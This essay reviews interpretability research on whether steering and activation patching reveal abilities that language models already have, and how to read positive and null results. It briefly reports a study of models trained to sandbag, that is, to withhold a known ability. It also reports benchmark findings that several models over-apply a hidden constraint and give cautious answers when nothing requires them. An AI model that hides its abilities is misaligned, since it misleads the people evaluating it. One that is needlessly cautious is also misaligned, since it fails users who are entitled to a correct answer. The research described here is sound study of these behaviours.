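One of these problems is to count the ways to arrange five blue plates, two red, two green and one orange around a circular table with the green plates apart. All six of Qwen's samples were wrong. The run with the random vector correctly gave 588, while the run with zeros treated the plates as all different and gave 282,240. But ordinary greedy decoding also gave 588, so this problem didn't need an intervention.

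Zhou and colleagues conclude that some problems look too hard for a model only because sampling doesn't find the solution. They don't claim that the unmodified model would solve them. Their results still look like good support for latent capability, since a vector of zeros can't contain the answer to a problem about plates.

However, choosing problems that the model had failed six times could produce the same result without any intervention. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten. It will fail six independent attempts 53% of the time ($0.9^6 = 0.53$), and six new attempts will then solve it 47% of the time. Even a low success rate on the set-aside problems would be enough to produce the whole result. Six new attempts would solve 10.3% of them if each attempt succeeded about 1.8% of the time, and 22.9% if each succeeded about 4.2% of the time.

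The obvious control is to draw six new samples on the same problems. Zhou and colleagues don't include this in their main comparison, but for another test they drew up to nine samples per problem, which allows a smaller version of it. Here are the GSM8K problems that remained unsolved after six samples, and how many of them two new samples solved, compared with two of the altered runs:

| Model | Unsolved after six samples | Solved by two new samples | Solved with zeros or the random vector | Solved by any of the six greedy runs |
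|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83 | 8 | 10–12 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 9 | 4–7 | 10 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 54 | 8 | 7–8 | 11 |
| **Total** | 246 | 28 | 26–32 | 48 |

The fourth column gives ranges because the published counts combine those two runs with ordinary greedy decoding. Two new samples did about as well as two interventions. This was also true for the two Llama models on MATH, where two new samples solved 39 of 578 unsolved problems and the two interventions solved between 26 and 46.

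Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing one sample in a fixed budget with a run that used the average activation over the prompt. This solved an average of 1.66 more problems per 1,000. On the mathematics benchmarks, it helped in four of the eight combinations of model and benchmark and hurt in the other four.

They also found that different replacements solved largely different problems, and take this as evidence that the replacements explore different routes to an answer. But two ordinary samples would also succeed on partly different problems. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 made the effect larger. In Qwen on GSM8K, the number of problems unsolved after four samples rose from 67 to 82, and the greedy runs solved 26 of them instead of 14. This fits the selection explanation too, since less varied samples are more likely to miss a problem the model can often solve.

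Some of the successes may not be real solutions. On MMLU-Pro, the greedy runs solved 25% to 29% of the missed questions, but six random guesses among ten options would include the right one 47% of the time. One GSM8K success is on a garbled question about the difference between two co-workers' wages, which the question itself gives as $1.50 per hour. Two of the altered runs answered $20, which matches the answer key but doesn't follow from any sensible reading of the question.

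Many of the other problems were probably within the models' abilities, since unmodified models solved some of them on a seventh or eighth attempt. The interventions add little to that evidence, and they don't support weak activation as the explanation for the failures. The changes just started the model on a different solution, much as drawing another sample does, without strengthening a mechanism for counting plates.

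### An output the model had not learned to compute

An intervention can also restore an answer by supplying the result of a computation that the model can't do. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a clear case in Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once.

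Early in training, the models temporarily prefer John, the repeated name. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the version with 160 million weights gave the right name the higher logit in 31.7% of prompts. On average, the right name's logit was 0.75 below the repeated name's at that point and 3.79 above it by the end of training.

In the finished model, one attention head accounts for much of the performance by lowering the logit of the repeated name. It directs 93% of its attention to the second "John". The checkpoint at step 2,000 hasn't yet learned this computation. The same head directs less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" and has almost no direct effect on John's logit.

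Dahiya and Blondin ran the finished model on each prompt, recorded the head's output and inserted it into the early checkpoint at the same place. This activation graft raised the right name's logit relative to John's by 0.58. Inserting the output of another head, chosen because its output was similar in size, raised it by only 0.01. In the 410-million-weight model, the graft moved the average difference between the two logits from −0.70 to +0.05, so the early checkpoint gave the right name a slightly higher logit than John on average.

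Inserting a vector from the finished model improved the early checkpoint's answers without changing its weights, but the checkpoint did not already have the ability. The finished model had read the prompt and worked out which name to suppress, which determines the answer when there are only two names. This would be easy to overlook because the vector doesn't spell out a name and comes from the corresponding head of the same network.

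Dahiya and Blondin also copied the trained head's weights into the early checkpoint and let the checkpoint compute the head's output for itself:

| Model | Average logit difference, before → after | Accuracy after | Share of the gap to the finished model closed | Share closed by eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 → +0.85 | 68.7% | 35% | −5% |
| 410M | −0.70 → +1.88 | 89.3% | 68% | 11% |
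| 1B | −0.54 → +0.98 | 81.0% | 41% | 6% |

This transplant changes the weights, so it doesn't show that the early checkpoint already had the ability. It does show that the checkpoint's earlier layers already supplied what the head needs to compute its output, and the graft shows that the later layers could use that output. The early checkpoint mainly lacked the head's own computation, and multiplying the untrained head's output by as much as 16 didn't make up for it.

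Another of their experiments shows that even a vector that carries no information can restore an answer without revealing an ability. In the 160M checkpoint, they overwrote the residual stream at the second "John" with random vectors in layers 3 to 5. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.17, so the right name now had the higher logit on average. Activations from a prompt in which Alice gave the drink raised the difference about as much, to +0.20.

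This probably happened because both replacements hid the repetition of John's name. Mary and John then each appear once, so the model has little basis for choosing between them. In the finished model, which uses the repetition correctly, the same random replacement cut the difference from +3.79 to −0.34. The intervention had replaced a systematic error with near-random choice, which counts as a large improvement for a model that starts well below chance.

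### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) apply the argument more ambitiously to thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they propose that the underlying base models can already carry out individual reasoning steps, and that the extra training mainly teaches when to use each one.

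To test this, they let a thinking model guide a base model. They used a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in the thinking model's solutions into categories, such as performing a calculation or breaking down a problem. For each category, they trained a vector on places where the base model would have chosen a different token from the thinking model. Adding the vector made the base model more likely to write what the thinking model had written. During the test, the base model wrote the solution while the thinking model processed the same text, and the thinking model's activations determined where to add a vector and which one.

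In the 2026 revision of the paper, the results depended strongly on how the thinking model had learned to reason. These examples are from MATH500, a set of competition problems:

| Base model | How the thinking model learned | Base model alone | Steered base model | Thinking model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
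| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitating a stronger model | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

Across three benchmarks, steering closed on average about 76% of the gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning and about 11% for the five trained wholly or partly by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches new steps, although they accept that their vectors may have failed to capture what the imitation-trained models learned.

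The controls are good. In the two pairs of models used for these checks, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random vectors of the same length made the base model worse than it was without steering. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap in the larger model and made the smaller one worse.

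The base model writes all the text, including the numbers and the algebra, and it was steered on only 5% to 12% of tokens when the thinking model guiding it had been trained by reinforcement learning. But deciding when to take a step can be a large part of the ability. In one problem, the task is to find the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ if $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1. The steered Qwen2.5-32B first got 1, then wrote that this seemed too low, tried $a=8$, $b=-8$, $c=1$, and got the right answer, 17. The base model can evidently check those values. It is unclear whether it could have detected the error on its own, because the thinking model was also processing the text and may have detected it.

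In Theron's experiments, low confidence ratings helped after a wrong step and hurt after a correct one. A guide that can tell wrong steps from correct ones therefore supplies useful information, even if it never writes a number.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens can't convey enough information to produce the right answers, but a rough calculation suggests that it can. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and the guide steers 30 of them, picking one of 15 categories each time. The choice of positions can convey about 160 bits and the choice of categories about 120, while a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. The guide is unlikely to have been passing on final answers, because these vectors would be a very clumsy way to send a number. But it could easily convey which approach to take and when the work has gone wrong.

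The size of the gap between the base and thinking models also depends on the prompt. Venhoff and colleagues gave the base models a bare question-and-answer prompt, so that any reasoning would come from the steering, but also told the thinking models to reason step by step. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 97.2% for its thinking model. In the first version of the paper, the same base model scored 92.6% without steering. That is 23.1 points higher, which equals 83% of the gap that steering had to close. The higher score makes it more likely that the base model had the ability, but it also suggests that a better prompt could bring out much of it.

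These results are therefore fairly strong evidence that the base models could carry out many of the steps, but weaker evidence that they could solve the problems. A more direct test would use the base model's own activations to choose where to steer and which category to use.

### Controls for a positive result

Suppose a model answers 1130 to 847 + 293, but gives the correct answer, 1140, when a researcher amplifies some of its neurons. To show that the model could already add, the researcher would need to choose the neurons and the amplification factor using other sums, then test them on many new ones. If the test uses only sums that the model has failed, the researcher should also give the unmodified model the same number of fresh attempts, because it will get some of those sums right on another try without the intervention.

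The researcher should also try random neurons or a random direction, and count the answers that each intervention spoils as well as those it corrects. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) does both in testing whether steering can reproduce what a model gained from further training. At one strength, steering corrected 11.7% of answers and spoiled 1.5%, while random directions corrected 1.5% and spoiled 2.9%. The percentages imply a sample of 137 items, so steering corrected 16 and spoiled 2, while random directions corrected 2 and spoiled 4. A prompt is another useful comparison, because it is a simpler way to show that the ability is there. In this test, a suitable prompt got 55.5% of answers right, and steering at a slightly lower strength got 56.9%.

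Activations inserted from another run shouldn't come from a run on the same question or from a model that can do something the tested model can't. A steering vector should also work at about the size of the differences in activations that occur naturally between runs. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, vectors that restored translations and past tenses had almost no effect at that size.

The corrected answers should also pass Harding and Sharadin's input-changing check with the same neurons and factor. An intervention that only pushes the model towards "1140" would fail this check, as would one that only makes the model's usual wrong answer less likely.

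Finally, the researcher can try the intervention where the model certainly lacks the ability. For arithmetic, they could use an early checkpoint that hasn't learned to add. For facts, they could ask about events after the model's training ended. If steering produced correct answers to 5% of those questions, luck and inference could explain most of the corrections that Simhi and colleagues found on unknown facts. If it produced almost none, those corrections would be much better evidence that the models had stored some of the facts.

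## If interventions fail, is the ability missing?

Researchers can also test interventions on abilities that a model certainly has. If interventions often fail there too, a failed intervention is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, ran such a test on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu studied the model's wrong answers to questions it got right at least six times. Someone guessing among five options would be right on six or more of the ten attempts for only 0.6% of questions, so luck explains few of these cases.

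These errors, which Liu calls "overthinking", made up 31% of the model's wrong answers. Liu requires the wrong answer to be over 200 tokens long, but more than 99% of all wrong answers were that long, so we can infer little about the cause from the name.

Taking the most common of the ten answers corrects every one of these errors, but Liu's definition of them guarantees this, because an answer given six times out of ten must be the most common. More informatively, voting raised accuracy across all 1,273 test questions by 7.4 points, to 72.7%.

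A probe was only modestly successful at distinguishing overthinking errors from other wrong answers. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for labelling every error "other", and it detected only 34% of the overthinking errors.

Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model, varying the direction, layer and strength. None reliably raised accuracy, and one lowered it by 12.1 points. In a typical set-up, Liu added the difference between the average activations for right answers and for one kind of wrong answer. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but the published rates imply that steering corrected about 142 wrong answers and made about 144 right ones wrong. A test on only the questions the model got wrong without steering would have shown that steering corrected 32% of them. Some of those answers would probably have changed anyway, since accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4%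 between runs.

Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small real gain, so a single null result is weak evidence against one. If the 29 tests had been independent, the chance of all of them missing such a gain would have been about 0.2%. The true chance is higher because the tests reused the same questions and similar directions. To check the code, Liu also steered the model towards refusing borderline requests. Refusals rose from 4 in 50 to at most 9 in 50, so the steering changed the model's behaviour.

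### Directions that overlap with the task

Liu's explanation is that the direction marking these errors overlaps with the computation that produces right answers. One piece of evidence is a specificity ratio. Let $v$ be the direction that separates right answers from overthinking errors, and $\bar v$ the average of the corresponding directions for three kinds of error. The ratio is the share of $v$'s squared length that does not lie along $\bar v$:

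$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\lVert v - \text{proj}_{\bar v}\,v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

If $\bar v$ points along the first axis and $v$ is (0.94, 0.34), the ratio is about 0.12. Liu measured 0.119, so most of the direction separates right answers from wrong ones in general. The direction for refusing requests, which did respond to steering, had a ratio of 0.999. Two directions are too few to show that the ratio predicts whether steering works.

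A low ratio also doesn't show that the model uses the direction to answer questions. Erasing the direction during a run gives better evidence. This corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. Erasing ten random directions, tested on 300 of the questions, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. But a random direction among 4,096 dimensions holds on average only 1/4,096 of the squared length of the activations, probably much less than Liu's direction does. A fairer control would be to erase other directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along Liu's.

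Steering along the direction that carries the error signal spoiled about as many answers as it corrected. Liu accepts two possibilities, either of which would help explain this. The error signal may share a direction with the computation, or the direction may itself be necessary for correct reasoning.

Timing may also help explain why the intervention failed. Liu's probe read the last token of the finished answer. A probe that read the activations before the model began to write was right only 54.4% of the time, against 50% by chance. The signal therefore seems to form as the model writes, perhaps after it has made the mistake.

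Liu got better results with a more flexible intervention, a small network trained to move the activations of failed answers towards the average for right answers, by an amount that depended on the current activations. At one of the layers where fixed directions had failed, the network corrected 140 answers and made 104 right answers wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. The gain is modest and comes from a single test, but it suggests that the earlier null results were partly due to using the same direction for every question.

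### The right place and the wrong operation

If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who take it may die more often than those who don't, even if the drug helps. Xun trained a tiny model, with 25.7 million weights, on abstract puzzles of this sort. The model receives records from an invented world and must predict what would happen if someone set one quantity to a chosen value. When the correlation in those records is misleading, the model's predictions still tend to follow that correlation.

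In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), Xun removed the misleading records from the prompt and left the results of a few experiments. The model then succeeded in 7 of 9 worlds, which shows that it already had the ability and that the records had been suppressing it.

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) tried to release the ability without changing the prompt. Xun preregistered the measures and the thresholds for success. In the first intervention, a patch, Xun replaced the activations in a few layers at the tokens containing the records with those from a run in which the records were blank.

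To measure the effect, let $\Delta$ be how much the model's prediction changes when the quantity being set rises by one unit. The share of the suppressed behaviour that the patch restores is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{normal}}}{\Delta_{\text{blank}} - \Delta_{\text{normal}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 0.8 normally, −0.4 with blank records and −0.27 with the patch, then $R$ is 0.89. The average $R$ at the best site was also 0.89. But only 48 of the 608 worlds that Xun screened met the criteria for this test, so the result describes a small, selected group.

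Xun then tried adding a direction at the same site. For each prompt, this was the difference between the blank-record and normal activations, averaged over the tokens. To judge the result, Xun fitted a straight line to the predictions across 50 worlds:

$$\Delta = a \times \text{true effect} + b$$

A perfect model would have $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The intercept $b$ measures the constant pull towards the misleading correlation, and Xun had set 0.08 as the maximum value for success.

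| Strength of the added direction | Slope $a$ | Intercept $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.382 |
| Half | 0.677 | 0.311 |
| Full | 0.572 | 0.264 |

The intercept fell by only 39% of the required amount, and even that overstates the improvement, because the slope and the intercept both fell by about 31% of their original values, as they would if steering had multiplied every prediction of $\Delta$ by 0.69. Shrinking the predictions doesn't correct their direction. Among 27 worlds where the true effect was negative, the model got the direction wrong in 25 without steering and in 21 with it.

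Xun concludes that adding a direction at this site, whether fixed or tailored to the prompt, can't release the ability. But the failure may be due more to the averaging than to the adding. If the activations need to change by +2 at one token and by −2 at another, the average change is zero. At a single layer, adding each token's own difference would turn the normal activations into the blank-record ones, just as a patch does. The site was right, but the operation probably lost information that the patch kept.

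In an earlier stage of the study, the intervention had failed for a simpler reason. Xun had trained a detector to decide when to steer, and it triggered on none of the 2,400 runs that needed steering and on about 7% of the runs that didn't. Xun first recorded that the intervention had disturbed the model without helping it, and only later discovered from the logs that the runs that needed steering had never been steered.

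In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied models trained to withhold a known ability. They report that setting an internal value restored the ability where adding a direction often failed.

### Constraints that models apply too much or too little

Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most frontier models tested in early 2026 answered "walk", overlooking the fact that the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested 14 models on 100 scenarios with a hidden constraint of this sort. Each scenario also had a version in which the constraint didn't apply and another that stated it outright. These are the accuracies for five of the models:

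| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint doesn't apply | Constraint stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 79.2% | 50.5% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 60.4% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.2% | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5% | 86.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% |

Seven models, including Llama-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, over-applied the constraint, often giving the cautious answer when nothing required it. The two GPT-OSS models under-applied it. The other five were balanced, with accuracy differing by no more than ten points between versions, though Qwen3-14B still got about a quarter of each version wrong.

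Stating the constraint raised every model's accuracy, though Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 90.7% to 91.0%. A neutral sentence in the same place lowered every model's accuracy, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. GPT-OSS-20B can evidently use the constraint once it is stated, but this doesn't show that the model can identify the constraint by itself.

Weak activation could explain why the GPT-OSS models under-apply the constraint. It doesn't explain Llama-4's errors well when the constraint doesn't apply, and strengthening the constraint would probably make those errors more common. Some prompts had a similar effect. Across ten models, telling the models to list the preconditions first raised accuracy by 4 points when the constraint applied and lowered it by about 40 points when it didn't.

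Li and colleagues used probes on the internal activations of two of the models. The probes identified whether the constraint applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B, though they may have relied partly on differences in wording between the versions. Li and colleagues then ran the version that stated the constraint, recorded one layer's activations at the last token, and patched them into a run of the original version.

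In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the right answer's average lead over the tempting one from 1.40 to 7.78 nats (units of log probability). When the constraint didn't apply, the patch lowered the right answer's lead by only 0.84 nats, whereas a patch that merely carried over the answer "drive" should have made the model favour driving there too. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch barely changed the lead, from 0.49 to 0.42 nats.

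Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the constraint but doesn't use it in its decision. However, their measure, the right answer's lead at the end of the prompt, seems to be a poor guide to this model's answers. When the constraint didn't apply, the lead averaged only 0.05, yet the model got 86.8% of scenarios right. When the constraint did apply, the lead was larger but the model was right less often. GPT-OSS-20B may decide later, while it writes out its reasoning. Li and colleagues also accept that patching several layers might have worked where patching one did not.

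The experiment included only one balanced model and one that under-applies the constraint, so it can't show that patching generally fails in models that under-apply it. It also didn't include the models that over-apply it.

### When many layers support the same answer

When a patch fails, the relevant information may have been encoded both at the patched site and elsewhere. The usual interpretation, given in *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, is that it was encoded elsewhere instead.

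Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found what seems to be an example in long calculations. Qwen-2.5-72B gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus sign where it needed a plus. It then did the rest of the calculation correctly. Agarwal and colleagues traced such errors in five models mainly to feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. They then replayed each faulty solution up to the wrong sign and subtracted a direction that favours a minus.

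In Llama-3.3-70B, the intervention changed the sign in 13 of 14 held-out calculus errors. In Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small, it changed 24% to 70% of the signs, depending on the model and task. In Phi-4, it changed almost none. About 15 of Phi-4's layers contributed to the sign, and the sign it wrote had a median lead of 17.8 logits. But Phi-4 writes plus signs correctly in other solutions, so here too a large deficit doesn't show that the ability is missing.

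Correcting a wrong minus with this subtraction doesn't show that the model had worked out the right sign. The same subtraction also made models write a plus where a minus was right, so it mostly pushed them towards a plus.

Backup contributions can also hide a component's role when a researcher switches it off. Suppose three components each add 2 to the decision margin and everything else subtracts 3, so the margin is +3. Removing one component lowers the margin to +1, and the answer stays the same. But if that component contributes −3 in a run with the opposite answer, patching in that value lowers the margin to −2 and changes the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this difference in an idealised model, where patching any one of several components can change a decision that removing any one of them does not.

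### How often steering works on tasks a model can do

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three methods transfer between models. It used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. All of the models are now at least a year and a half old.

Two of the methods try to replace worked examples with a vector. The tasks were simple, such as giving the opposite of a word, the past tense of a verb or the capital of a country. A task vector replaces the activations at one layer with those from a prompt that contains examples. A function vector combines the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds it at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues compared each method with the accuracy that the same model reached after five worked examples. This is how often the best setting recovered a given share of that accuracy:

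| Method | At least half recovered | At least 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% of model–task pairs | 20% |
| Function vector, wider search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Even after a search over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads, the function vector recovered less than half of the accuracy in 24% of the pairs. These figures probably overstate how well the methods work, because they use the setting that did best on each task. Some models did not respond at any layer. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks, so a researcher who copied a setting from an earlier paper could easily get a null result.

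The third method, DoLa, is based on an idea very close to weak activation. Its developers supposed that neurons storing a fact make the right answer more probable in the later layers, but not always enough to make it the most probable. DoLa therefore scores each token by how many times more probable it has become since an earlier layer. If the right answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.30 and a wrong answer's rises from 0.20 to 0.40, DoLa scores the right answer higher, because its probability has grown 30-fold while the wrong answer's has only doubled.

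The original study tested DoLa only on the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models and measured how often each picked the right option on TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose in two, stayed the same in five and fell in three. In the four models whose layers they plot, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low, then rose sharply at the same layer. DoLa favors the answer whose probability grows more across layers. If both answers start at 0.001 and the right one ends at 0.30 and the wrong one at 0.40, DoLa keeps the error. DoLa's failure is evidence against this way of finding a weakly active fact, but it doesn't show that the fact is missing.

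Failing to find an answer inside a model is also weak evidence that the ability is missing. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used the logit lens, which converts activations at earlier layers into logits the way the model converts its final ones. Across 12 tasks and six models, function vectors sometimes produced right answers that the lens couldn't find at any layer. Nadaf also examined ten such cases with a trained non-linear probe, and in five, no method found the answer.

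### What a null result leaves open

The effect of a null result depends on how often the intervention works when the ability is present. Call this probability $s$, and suppose that the intervention never works when the ability is absent. A null result then multiplies the odds of absence by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

The probability that an intervention succeeds when the ability is present, $s$, is 0.47 for function vectors with default settings and 0.76 after the wider search. If the ability seems equally likely to be present or absent beforehand, a failed intervention raises the probability of absence from 50% to 65% in the first case and to 81% in the second. Both values of $s$ come from simple tasks for which researchers had designed the method, and $s$ is probably lower for multi-step arithmetic or medical reasoning.

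The first things to check are whether the intervention actually ran and whether the measurement tracks the model's answers. If both are fine, four explanations remain:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wrong site | The same operation works at other layers or tokens, or at several places at once |
| Wrong operation | Another operation, such as patching, works at the same site |
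| Entangled computation | The intervention corrects some answers and spoils about as many |
| True absence | Varied interventions fail on this task but work on similar tasks that the model can do |

If a model fails at three-digit sums such as 847 + 293, a researcher could first show that an intervention corrects its occasional errors on two-digit sums, which it usually gets right. If the same intervention fails on three-digit sums at every site and strength tried, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the ability. The evidence is stronger if the model also does no better than guessing across many samples, prompt wordings and worked examples, and if a small amount of training doesn't improve its answers to new sums.

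The best evidence that an ability is missing comes from identifying the part the model lacks. Dahiya and Blondin did this when they traced an early Pythia checkpoint's errors mainly to one attention head that hadn't yet learned its computation.
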